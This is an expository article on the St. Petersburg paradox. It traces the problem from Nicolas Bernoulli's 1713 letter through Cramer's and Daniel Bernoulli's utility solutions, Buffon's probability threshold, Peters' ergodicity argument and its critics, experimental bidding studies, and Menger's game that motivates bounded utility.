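# Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and the St. Petersburg paradox

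## The St. Petersburg game and its infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game whose average payout, calculated by the usual method, is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play it. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known answer in 1738, in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, from which the problem takes its name. Daniel argued that people should value money by its usefulness to them rather than by its quantity. Economists and decision theorists still build on that idea.

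### The rules and the sum

Peter tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, he pays Paul one ducat (a gold coin). If it happens on the second, he pays two, on the third four, and so on, so that a first heads on toss n pays 2^(n−1) ducats. Daniel Bernoulli used these terms in his paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

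Mathematicians of the time priced a gamble by its expected value, the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays ten ducats on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of five ducats, and over many tosses the average winnings per toss settle near that figure.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payout in ducats | Probability × payout |
|---|---|---|---|
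| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^(n−1) | 1/2 |

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the payout, so every row adds half a ducat to the expected value. The first ten rows come to 5 ducats and the first hundred to 50. In general, the first 2n rows come to n ducats, so the total has no limit, even though every prize Paul could win is finite.

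Paul will probably win very little. Half the time he gets one ducat, and three times out of four he gets no more than two. If he paid 20 ducats to play, he would come out ahead only if the first five tosses were all tails, a chance of 1 in 32. Nicolas thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, guessed that few of us would pay even $25. In a literature survey, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) mentions a class of students in which most offered two or three dollars and none offered more than eight.

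Many replies to the paradox depend on separating an amount of money from what it is worth to someone. Utility is a number that measures that worth. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, calculated as in the table but with utilities in place of ducats. A person's utility is bounded if it has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. It may still rise forever beneath that ceiling, as the series 50, 75, 87.5 and so on rises towards 100 without passing it. Utility is unbounded if it has no such ceiling, so that for any level of utility, some outcome has a higher one.

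### From a die in 1713 to a printed paper in 1738

Nicolas first described the game with a die, in a letter he sent from Basel on 9 September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French mathematician who had written a book on games of chance. Nicolas asked what a player should expect to win if he throws until a six comes up and collects 1 coin if it comes on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. He promised that Montmort would find something "most curious". Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but did not work it out.

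Nicolas Bernoulli worked out the game's value for Montmort in letters translated as Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Let x be the value of the game. The player has a 1/6 chance of winning one coin immediately. Otherwise he faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 5·2x)/6, which gives x = −1/4. But the value can't be negative, because the player can't lose money. The algebra fails because it assumes that x is finite. Each term in the sum for the expected value is 5/3 times the previous one, so the total grows without limit. Montmort was unwilling to give up the usual rule. He kept promising to send his thoughts, and at the end of 1716 he asked for more time because he was "absent-minded and lazy".

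Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, took the question up again in a letter of 21 May 1728. He replaced the die with a coin and offered two solutions. Nicolas passed the coin version on to Daniel, then working in St. Petersburg, and Daniel sent back a draft of his own theory on 4 July 1731. Nicolas did not tell him what Cramer had written until April 1732. Daniel thought it "miraculous" that they had independently reached such similar theories, and he quoted Cramer's letter at the end of his paper. The Academy printed the paper in Latin in 1738. The economics journal *Econometrica* published Louise Sommer's English translation in 1954.

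Daniel Bernoulli reported in print that his cousin Nicolas was "in no way dissatisfied" with the theory as a guide for a man weighing his own prospects. Nicolas was less satisfied than that suggests. In his letter, he called the theory most ingenious but said it did not resolve the central difficulty. He wanted to know what one player justly owes another for the chance to play, and he did not see how one man's pleasure in money could settle that. Most later writers have followed Daniel and asked how much a given person should reasonably pay.

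### A counterexample to a rule

The game is a counterexample to the rule that one should always take the option with the higher expected value. Under that rule, Paul should hand over his savings, his house and any other finite sum for a single game that will most likely pay him one or two ducats. If that is absurd, the rule is wrong as a general rule, however well it works for ordinary bets. The game's own rules are clear, and the sum does grow without limit. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nobody derives a formal contradiction from them, so the game is not a paradox in the strict sense.

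One can also accept the conclusion, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover gave an argument for doing so. Suppose Peter calls the game off if heads has not come up by the tenth toss, or by the eleventh, or the twelfth. These shortened games have expected values of 5, 5.5 and 6 ducats, and the full game is at least as good as any of them. Since the cut-off can be as late as one likes, the full game must be worth more than any finite price. The step from the shortened games to the full one looks sound to me, because the full game adds prizes and takes nothing away. But the argument assumes that each shortened game is worth its expected value. A game cut off after 2,000 tosses has an expected value of 1,000 ducats, and anyone who would refuse to pay that for the full game would also refuse to pay it for the shortened one. The argument will therefore persuade only people who already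 price long but finite games by expected value.

### Early ways out

Cramer's first proposal was to cap the value of the prizes. He wrote that a very large fortune would give him no more pleasure than ten or twenty million ducats, and so would not tempt him any more to play. For ease of calculation he set the cap at 2^24, or 16,777,216 ducats, and treated every larger prize as equal to that. The first 24 tosses pay less than the cap and each add half a ducat to the expected value, for a total of 12. From the 25th toss on, the prize counts as 2^24 while its probability keeps halving, so these tosses add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which sums to 1. The game is then worth 13 ducats.

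Bernoulli objected that the right figure was 12, arguing that Paul should ignore anything after the 24th toss. Cramer's arithmetic is correct, because Paul still collects the later prizes even though they no longer grow.

This is a crude form of bounded utility, in which every ducat is worth the same up to the ceiling and nothing beyond it. Whether there is a ceiling matters much more than its exact height, since doubling the height adds only half a ducat to the price. Cramer himself doubted that there was one, conceding that 100 million gives more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

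Nicolas replied that Cramer had missed the real reason people refuse to pay 20 coins for the game. They refuse because they are nearly sure to lose their stake and treat the small chance of a great prize as no chance, not because a hundred million is no better to them than ten million. On that view one should change the probabilities. If sensible people regard every prize above 20 coins as impossible, only the prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 remain, and the game is worth two and a half coins. But Nicolas admitted that he could not say where a probability becomes small enough to ignore, or why 1/100 should be small enough and 1/99 should not. Cramer answered that he could find out how much wealth would satisfy him by consulting himself, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

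The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon tried to make the game's value finite by ignoring very small probabilities. In the essay of 1777 that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010), he looked for a risk that everyone ignores and chose sudden death. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours, and healthy men of that age do not worry about dying that day. Buffon concluded that a person should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. The first heads comes on toss 13 with a probability of 1 in 8,192 and on toss 14 with a probability of 1 in 16,384, so only the first thirteen tosses count and the game is worth 6.5 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli liked the principle but suggested 1 in 100,000, because the tables include people who are already ill. That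 threshold would count sixteen tosses and make the game worth 8 ducats. Buffon instead used a higher threshold for the game, about 1 in 1,000, because he reasoned that hope of money is weaker than fear of death. This leaves ten tosses and a price of 5 ducats.

Buffon also had a child play the game 2,048 times. The winnings came to 10,057 écus (the French coin he used in place of ducats), or just under five per game, and he took this as confirmation. This is weak support because the average depends on the number of games played. Buffon himself noticed that, by his own method, about a million games would give an average near ten. He replied that playing that many games, at two minutes each for six hours a day, would take more than 13 years, which he regarded as impossible in practice.

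The threshold has deeper problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people may be wrong to ignore the risks they do ignore. Its example is a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a rule that ignores tiny probabilities would ignore every possible order. The coin game has the same difficulty. The chance that the first heads comes on toss 14, or on any particular later toss, is below Buffon's threshold, but the chance that it comes *somewhere* after toss 13 is 1 in 8,192, which is above it. Whether Paul may ignore the big prizes then depends on whether he considers them separately or together.

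Buffon's idea works better as a description of how people behave. Neugebauer ran experiments in Hannover and Granada in which participants bid on versions of the game with different maximum lengths. The bids followed the same distribution for every version whose top prize exceeded 16 euros. The participants presumably had a use for more than 16 euros, so the result fits Nicolas's explanation better than Cramer's ceiling, though it doesn't show whether their bids were wise.

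A third group of writers rejected the offer because no bank could pay the large prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar. Suppose Peter owns 2^N ducats and pays out everything he has if the first N tosses are all tails. Each of those N tosses contributes half a ducat to the expected value. The run of N tails has a probability of 1/2^N and pays 2^N ducats, so it contributes one more ducat, for a total of N/2 + 1 ducats.

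| Peter's fortune in ducats | Expected value in ducats |
|---|---|
| 1,024 (2^10) | 6 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 11 |
| about 1.07 billion (2^30) | 16 |
| about 1.1 trillion (2^40) | 21 |

This is the formula behind Cramer's 13, but the cut-off applies here because the player cannot get more than the limit, not because he does not want more, as Cramer assumed. Buffon made a similar rough estimate. Heads on the thirtieth toss would pay 536,870,912 écus, perhaps all the money in France, and ignoring later tosses makes the game worth 15 écus.

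This reply removes the infinite expected value for anyone deciding whether to play against a real opponent, but it does less to explain why people refuse. Under the rule, a player facing a bank with a trillion ducats should still be willing to pay up to 21, more than the 20 that Nicolas and Cramer thought no sensible person would give. The economist John Maynard Keynes similarly remarked that no sane Paul would accept the terms "even with an honest Peter".

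There are also reasons to keep studying the idealised game. The rule of maximising expected value is supposed to hold for every gamble, and an imagined case can refute a general rule as well as a real one can. Peter doesn't need infinite wealth to offer the game, because whatever Paul wins will be a finite sum, and Peter needs only a credible promise to raise it afterwards. The prizes also need not be money. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested religious or aesthetic experiences, and one could equally imagine days in heaven, which would not be limited by anyone's wealth.

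The most awkward reply for Jeffrey comes from Hájek and Michael Smithson. Suppose Paul thinks Peter is almost certainly lying, but sees a one-in-a-billion chance that Peter can pay any prize, however large. A billionth of an infinite expected value is still infinite. To avoid this result, Paul must give that possibility a probability of exactly zero, which is a much stronger claim than that Peter is probably lying.

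### Cramer's square root

Cramer's second proposal was that the worth of a sum grows with its square root, so that 40 million ducats give twice the pleasure of 10 million. It doesn't depend on a ceiling, a threshold or doubts about whether Peter can pay. The proposal was the first use of a smooth utility function, in which every extra ducat adds some value, but less than the one before.

The expected utility of the game is then

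½·√1 + ¼·√2 + ⅛·√4 + 1/16·√8 + …

or about 0.5 + 0.354 + 0.25 + 0.177 and so on. Each further toss still halves the probability, but doubling the prize now multiplies its utility by only √2, about 1.41. Every term is therefore about 71 per cent of the one before, and the series adds up to (2 + √2)/2, or roughly 1.71.

That figure is in units of utility, so Cramer converted it back into money. He wrote that the right price is the sum whose loss would cause pain equal to the expected pleasure of winning. Under his rule, the square root of this sum is 1.71, so the price is about 2.9 ducats. He thought this was closer than 13 ducats to what ordinary people would pay.

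Cramer did not claim to have found the true curve, and doubted that anyone could find a very reasonable one. He was content to show why a sensible man need not offer an infinite price. Nicolas noticed that Cramer had ignored what the player already owns. Cramer applied the square root to the winnings alone, so a beggar and a banker should both pay 2.9 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli applied a logarithm to the player's whole fortune.

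## How logarithmic utility gives the game a finite price

Daniel Bernoulli's paper begins with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that a very poor man who owned the ticket would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If he was right about both men, the ticket has no single correct price, because the usefulness of a sum of money depends on who receives it.

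Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to what the person already has. One ducat therefore adds as much utility for a man with 100 ducats as ten ducats do for a man with 1,000.

Bernoulli defined wealth broadly enough to include the ability to earn, so only someone starving to death has none. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly agree to stop begging permanently for fifty. If he would accept no less than a hundred, Bernoulli counted his wealth as a hundred.

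### From small gains to a geometric mean

Let x be a person's wealth, dx a tiny gain and dy the utility it adds. Bernoulli's assumption is then

dy = b dx/x

where b is a constant that sets the unit of utility. Adding up all the tiny gains between a starting wealth of a and a later wealth of x gives

y = b log(x/a).

Utility is measured from starting wealth, so y is zero when x equals a. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount, b log 2, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from one million to two million. A loss changes utility more than a gain of the same size. With natural logarithms, a person with 100 ducats gains 0.41b by winning 50 ducats and loses 0.69b by losing 50.

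Now suppose a gamble leaves its owner with wealth x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. To put a price on it, find the certain wealth P that has the same utility as the gamble's expected utility:

b log(P/a) = p₁ b log(x₁/a) + p₂ b log(x₂/a) + …

The constant b cancels, and so does a, because the probabilities add up to one. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

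P = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · …

This is a weighted geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. Subtracting the starting wealth gives the holder's value, P − a, which is the sure gain that someone who already owns the gamble would accept for it.

A man with 100 ducats and the lottery ticket will end up with either 100 or 20,100. The geometric mean is √(100 × 20,100), or about 1,418, so the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to him and he should sell it for 9,000. By the same rule, an owner should accept 9,000 only if his other wealth is below 40,500 ducats, and a buyer should pay 9,000 only if he starts with more than 49,500. The thresholds differ by exactly the price because the buyer has to pay 9,000 ducats before he holds the ticket.

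### The price of the St. Petersburg game

For Paul, who owns a ducats before the game, the rule gives a holder's value of

(a + 1)^(1/2) · (a + 2)^(1/4) · (a + 4)^(1/8) · (a + 8)^(1/16) · … − a

The product is finite even though it has infinitely many factors. Its logarithm is a sum in which each term is a probability times the logarithm of a final fortune. With every further toss the probability halves, while the doubled prize adds at most log 2, about 0.69, to the logarithm, so the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. For a man who starts with nothing, the base-2 logarithms of the prizes are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum is 0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, which equals exactly 1, so the game is worth 2¹ = 2 ducats to him.

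Bernoulli also gave approximate values for three larger fortunes. The table lists them with more exact figures and adds the buying price, which is the most Paul can pay without lowering his expected utility.

| Paul's wealth in ducats | Bernoulli's figure | Holder's value | Buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | he has nothing to pay with |
| 10 | about 3 | 3.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | about 4 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
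| 1,000 | about 6 | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| 1,000,000 | none given | 10.94 | 10.94 |

The next table shows where the game's value comes from when Paul starts with a fortune of 100 ducats. For selected tosses, it lists the natural logarithm of the ratio of his final wealth to 100 ducats, multiplied by the probability that the game ends on that toss.

| First heads on toss | Final wealth | log(final wealth/100) | × probability |
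|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.0100 | 0.00498 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.0198 | 0.00495 |
| 4 | 108 | 0.0770 | 0.00481 |
| 7 | 164 | 0.4947 | 0.00386 |
| 10 | 612 | 1.8116 | 0.00177 |
| 14 | 8,292 | 4.4179 | 0.00027 |
| all tosses together | | | 0.04296 |

The total of 0.04296 is the logarithm of 1.0439, so owning the game is as good for Paul as having a certain fortune of 104.39 ducats, and the holder's value is 4.39 ducats. In the expected-value calculation, every toss added half a ducat. With logarithmic utility, the first toss still adds almost exactly that, but the tenth adds about 0.18 of a ducat and the fourteenth less than 0.03.

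To find the buying price x, subtract it from every final fortune and require that Paul be no worse off than before:

(101 − x)^(1/2) · (102 − x)^(1/4) · (104 − x)^(1/8) · … = 100

The solution is about 4.36 ducats. After paying, Paul has 95.64 ducats and owns the game, which is worth 4.36 ducats to him at that level of wealth, so he is as well off as he was with his original 100. He has a seven-in-eight chance of losing money, since the first three prizes are all smaller than the price.

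Earlier in his paper, Bernoulli also described a third price, the stake whose loss would reduce utility by as much as the game is expected to add. For a fortune of 100 ducats, this price is 4.20 ducats. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, the physicist Ole Peters (2010) took it for Bernoulli's actual rule and wrote that Bernoulli never set down the buying-price condition. He based part of his attack on a later critic, Karl Menger, on the difference between the two prices. But Bernoulli does give the buying-price equation, at the end of his treatment of the game.

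Richer players should pay more, but only slightly. Suppose Paul's fortune doubles from a to 2a. Half the time he wins one ducat and has 2a + 1. The other half of the time he plays the original game with every prize doubled, which is worth twice as much to him as the original game was at a, because his fortune has doubled too. Under logarithmic utility, his position is worth the geometric mean of 2a + 1 and 2a plus the value of the doubled game. The difference between these amounts is small compared with his fortune, so their geometric mean is nearly their ordinary average, and the price rises by about half a ducat.

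The price rises by half a ducat each time the player's fortune doubles, so a price of 20 ducats requires a fortune of roughly 3 × 10¹¹ ducats. That is more than 500 times the 537 million coins that Buffon thought might be all the money in France. Bernoulli said only that the fortune would have to be tremendous.

### Caius and his cargo

Bernoulli also applied the rule to ordinary commercial risks. In his main example, a Petersburg merchant called Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive. At that time of year, five ships in a hundred sink on the way. Insurance costs 800 rubles, which Caius finds outrageous because the expected loss is only 500.

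If Caius has x rubles apart from the cargo, insurance leaves him with x + 9,200 for certain. Without it he has x + 10,000 with probability 0.95 and x with probability 0.05. The two are equally good when

(x + 10,000)^0.95 · x^0.05 = x + 9,200

or when x is about 5,043 rubles. With less than that he should pay the outrageous premium, because losing the ship would come close to ruining him. With more he should take the risk.

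The insurer gains 800 rubles if the ship arrives and loses 9,200 if it sinks, so he should offer the policy only if he owns at least 14,243 rubles. A merchant with 3,000 rubles and an insurer with 20,000 would therefore both gain expected utility from the contract, although the merchant loses money on average. At a premium of 600, the merchant's threshold rises to 20,478 rubles and the insurer's to 29,878. Below 500, no insurer should offer the policy, however rich he is. Under expected value alone, Caius should never pay more than 500 and nobody should insure him for less, so no price benefits both sides.

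Under the rule, a cargo is also worth more when it is split between ships. Suppose a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten is lost on the route. He should value the goods at 6,751 ducats if they travel in one ship and 7,033 if they are split equally between two. Even a fair bet is a loss under the rule. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a coin toss, each has an even chance of ending up with 50 or 150 ducats. That prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, which is less than the 100 each started with. Bernoulli took this as nature's advice to avoid dice.

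### Why a logarithm?

All of these results depend on a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. Many curves do this, including Cramer's square root, which also makes the price of the game finite. Bernoulli based his argument for the logarithm on income. He compared a man whose fortune of 100,000 ducats yields 5,000 a year with a man who has the same numbers in half-ducats. He held that a ducat means exactly as much to the first man as a half-ducat does to the second, which would make a gain of one ducat worth twice as much to the poorer man.

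This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The second man is poorer, since his half-ducats buy half as much bread, and it is an open question whether half a ducat matters as much to him as a whole one does to his neighbour. Under Cramer's square-root utility, an extra ducat is worth about 1.41 times as much to the poorer man, not twice as much, and the example doesn't rule this out. Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom and so values them more than a poorer free man would.

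Bernoulli wrote that his propositions "harmonize perfectly with experience", but he offered no measurements. According to Neugebauer, the economist Francis Edgeworth objected in 1881 that the logarithm was as arbitrary as any other curve of the same general shape.

### The logarithm as a rate of growth

Peters proposed a justification for the logarithm that doesn't require a utility function. An expected value averages over all possible outcomes of one round, whereas a person lives through a single sequence of rounds. If each round multiplies his wealth by some factor, his final wealth is his starting wealth times all those factors, so his average growth factor per round is their geometric mean. Over many rounds, this approaches the probability-weighted geometric mean of the possible factors. The logarithm of this limit is the long-run growth rate of his wealth, and its formula is identical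 to Bernoulli's expected gain in logarithmic utility. Peters therefore arrives at the same buying prices as Bernoulli.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) illustrates the difference with a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Wealth grows by an expected 5 per cent a round, but one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, a player who began with $1 has an expected wealth of about $131, while a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a cent. A few extremely lucky sequences account for the high average.

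The result depends on how the bets repeat. If each round adds or subtracts a fixed sum regardless of the player's wealth, Peters and Gell-Mann find that the ordinary expected value, without a logarithm, describes his long-run gains. They also say that their methods are not meant for a bet after which the player dies. Nicolas posed Paul's game as a single offer, so to apply the growth rate to it, Peters has to assume that Paul will keep meeting similar gambles for a long time. This assumption fits investors fairly well, but most people would refuse to pay 20 ducats even if they never expected to see another such game.

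Peters went further and argued that economics rests on a mistake. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth generally isn't ergodic, but Peters held that expected utility theory assumes it is. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, replied that the theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks gambles by their probabilities and the utilities of their outcomes, and it applies equally to a choice that someone makes once.

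They also offered a counterexample to using the growth rate as a guide. A person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies her wealth by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which wipes her out. She has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finishing the second with $10 million. Yet the first has the higher growth rate, because the unlikely loss in the second is so large that it dominates the average logarithm.

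Virtually everyone would choose the second process, and over three rounds they would be right to. But the example is just as strong an objection to Bernoulli. Logarithmic utility uses the same formula and falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so it ranks the two processes in the same order. Doctor and his co-authors can avoid this objection by choosing a different utility function, which someone committed to the logarithm can't do.

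*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the growth rule with expected utility in deciding how much to invest in shares. Under the growth rule, the fraction of wealth held in shares equals their expected return above the safe rate, divided by the variance of the return. Expected utility, with a commonly used family of utility curves, divides that fraction by γ, which measures the investor's caution. The logarithm is the case γ = 1. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe rate with a volatility of 20 per cent, under the growth rule every investor would borrow to hold 125 per cent of her wealth in shares. Under expected utility, an investor with γ = 3 would hold about 42 per cent.

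So the growth rule agrees with expected utility only for people who already have logarithmic utility. Toda concedes that this will not persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. Toda's main objection is that the growth approach makes few testable predictions. For example, it gives no rule for how someone should divide income between spending and saving over a lifetime. The economist John Kay, writing with Matthew Ford, likewise concluded that growth rules alone do not provide a full theory of decisions.

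Peters cited one experiment in his favour, by David Meder and colleagues. Each participant started with about $150 and made 312 choices between even-chance gambles in each of two conditions. In one the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied it. People were more cautious in the second, as the growth reading predicts. Doctor and colleagues objected that participants received only a final sum based on ten randomly chosen rounds, and that the effect of repeated multiplication is hard to judge. People may have been more cautious with the multiplying gambles because they couldn't tell what they were choosing.

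### What people bid

Nobody can offer the full game for real money, but experimenters can offer shortened versions. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people in Magdeburg nine such games to play with their own money, with maximum lengths from one toss to nine. Each game paid 2 euros if heads first came on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, and nothing if heads never came. A game of up to N tosses therefore had an expected value of N euros, and it cost 25 cents less than that. Each person decided whether to play each game, and a random draw picked the one decision that counted.

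| Maximum tosses | Price in euros | Share who agreed to play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 87% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 87% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 53% |
| 6 | 5.75 | 43% |
| 7 | 6.75 | 27% |
| 8 | 7.75 | 20% |
| 9 | 8.75 | 17% |

Anyone who followed expected value would have accepted all nine, and 26 of the 30 turned down at least one. The decline is also in the direction Bernoulli's theory predicts, since longer games are riskier, but it is larger than the theory predicts. Under logarithmic utility, a person with more than about 1,700 euros should accept even the nine-toss game at 8.75 euros, and Bernoulli's definition of wealth includes a student's future earnings. The 57 per cent who refused the six-toss game acted as if their total wealth was less than about 155 euros. When stakes are this small compared with lifetime wealth, logarithmic utility is almost a straight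 line, so a person who maximises it has almost no reason to be cautious.

Neugebauer's auctions among students support the same conclusion. Bids stopped rising once the top prize passed a modest level. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what the game is worth to them. The prizes began at 1 euro, as in Bernoulli's version, and the median bid was 1.85 euros when Neugebauer announced no maximum prize. Logarithmic utility cannot produce that bid for anyone who owns at least 2 euros, because the full game is worth 2 ducats even to a man with nothing. The students may have doubted that their lecturer could pay the largest prizes, but they bid just as little when he capped the prizes.

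In Granada, the median bid rose only from 1.58 to 2.00 euros when the top prize increased from 32 to 1,024 euros, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a bidder with 1,000 euros, logarithmic utility predicts a rise from about 3.5 to about 5.5 euros.

Neugebauer also surveyed 361 people, mostly students. The median offer stayed at 3 euros for every top prize from 32 to 1,000. The average rose from 3.56 to 5.91 euros, but a few very high answers pulled it up. Stated offers also predicted behaviour poorly. Of the 99 people who said they would pay 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game when the interviewer offered it for 5.

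The survey gave some support to Bernoulli's claim that richer people would pay more for the game. Among people offered a top prize of at least 32 euros, stated offers were 0.75 euros higher for each step up in income category. In the lower categories, each step raises income by roughly 40 per cent, and logarithmic utility predicts that this would raise the offer by about a quarter of a euro. The survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out that smaller increase.

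## Menger's larger game and the case for a ceiling on utility

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the St. Petersburg game a finite price, but larger prizes can make the game's expected utility infinite. Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician and son of the economist Carl Menger, showed how in a paper he wrote in 1923. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, the editor of an Austrian economics journal rejected the paper because it contained too much mathematics. It appeared in 1934, after the economist Oskar Morgenstern became editor.

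### Prizes that outgrow the logarithm

Menger's game has the same coin and the same rules, but its prizes depend on the player's wealth, W. If heads first comes on toss n, the player wins

W·exp(2^n) − W

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With the prize, the player's wealth is W·exp(2^n). The natural logarithm reverses exp, so logarithmic utility rises by log(W·exp(2^n)/W) = 2^n. The probability of that prize is 1/2^n, so every toss adds exactly one unit to the expected utility.

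| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize as a multiple of W | Gain in logarithmic utility | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 53.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,980 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| n | 1/2^n | exp(2^n) − 1 | 2^n | 1 |

The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound, so the expected utility is infinite, as the expected value was in the original game.

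In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a general version for any utility curve that rises without limit. For every n, some amount of money has a utility of 2^n. If that amount is the prize for toss n, each toss again adds one unit of expected utility. For Cramer's square root, prizes of 4^n ducats are enough.

Menger's construction fails if utility has a ceiling, because it eventually needs a prize above that ceiling. Suppose no outcome can have a utility above 100. The first six tosses can pay prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which together add six units of expected utility. The seventh would need a prize with a utility of 128, which is impossible. The chance of reaching the seventh toss is 1/64, so all the prizes from that toss on add at most 100/64, or about 1.6 units. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) states as a theorem that a utility function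 gives every possible list of prizes a finite price if and only if it is bounded. Cramer's cap of 2^24 ducats was an early ceiling of this kind.

Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, but he did not think this fully explained how people gamble. He held that people underrate very small and very large probabilities and overrate medium ones. He also thought that a gambler's caution depends on both total wealth and how much of it exceeds what the gambler needs to maintain his standard of living.

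His remark about small probabilities resembles Nicolas Bernoulli's explanation, and it fits the low bids in Neugebauer's auctions. But underrating small probabilities doesn't remove the paradox unless people treat some of them as zero. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that gives small probabilities less than their full weight, for example by squaring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the weight of toss n falls from 1/2^n to 1/4^n, prizes with a utility of 4^n make the sum infinite again.

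### Did Menger forget the price?

Peters (2011) argued that Menger's paper contains two mistakes and does not refute logarithmic utility. Menger had written that "no normal person would risk his total fortune or a substantial amount" in his game. But the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so someone who pays their whole fortune for a ticket will end up with at least that much. They risk nothing, and if they trust the offer they would be foolish to refuse.

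The other objection is to Arrow's conclusion that the player would pay any finite amount. Peters pointed out that Menger calculated how much utility a free ticket adds and never subtracted the price. Under logarithmic utility, a price that might ruin the player causes an infinite loss of utility. The worst result in Menger's game leaves the player with 7.4 times their starting wealth before paying, so a player who can borrow would pay anything up to that amount, but no more.

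Peters also used Bernoulli's third price, the stake whose loss would cancel the expected gain in utility. If the game stops after N tosses, this stake is W(1 − e^(−N)), where W is the player's wealth. It is 63 per cent of wealth for one toss and 99.3 per cent for five, and it never reaches 100 per cent.

Peters is right about the arithmetic of Menger's game, but a small change to the game restores most of Menger's point. The changed game pays nothing if the first toss lands heads and keeps all of Menger's other prizes, so the player now has an even chance of losing the whole stake.

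Suppose a player with logarithmic utility stakes 99 per cent of their wealth. If the first toss lands heads, they keep 1 per cent of their wealth, and their utility falls by log 100, or 4.61. Because this outcome has a probability of one half, it lowers expected utility by 2.30 units. The second toss adds just under one unit, and every later toss adds almost exactly one. By the fourth toss, the total gain exceeds the loss, and it keeps growing without limit, so the player should accept. The same is true of any stake below 100 per cent.

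The game doesn't even need to be infinite. Suppose it stops after a fixed number of tosses and pays nothing if they are all tails. The table lists shares of a player's wealth and, for each one, the shortest game on which a logarithmic player would stake that share.

| Share of wealth staked | Tosses needed | Chance of losing the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 62.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 56.3% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 53.1% |
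| 99.9999% | 8 | 50.4% |

Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, so a player who loses 99.9999 per cent of it is close to starving. Peters has shown that a player with logarithmic utility will refuse some prices, so Arrow's wording was wrong. Menger's broader claim still holds, because such a player would accept stakes that almost everyone would consider reckless.

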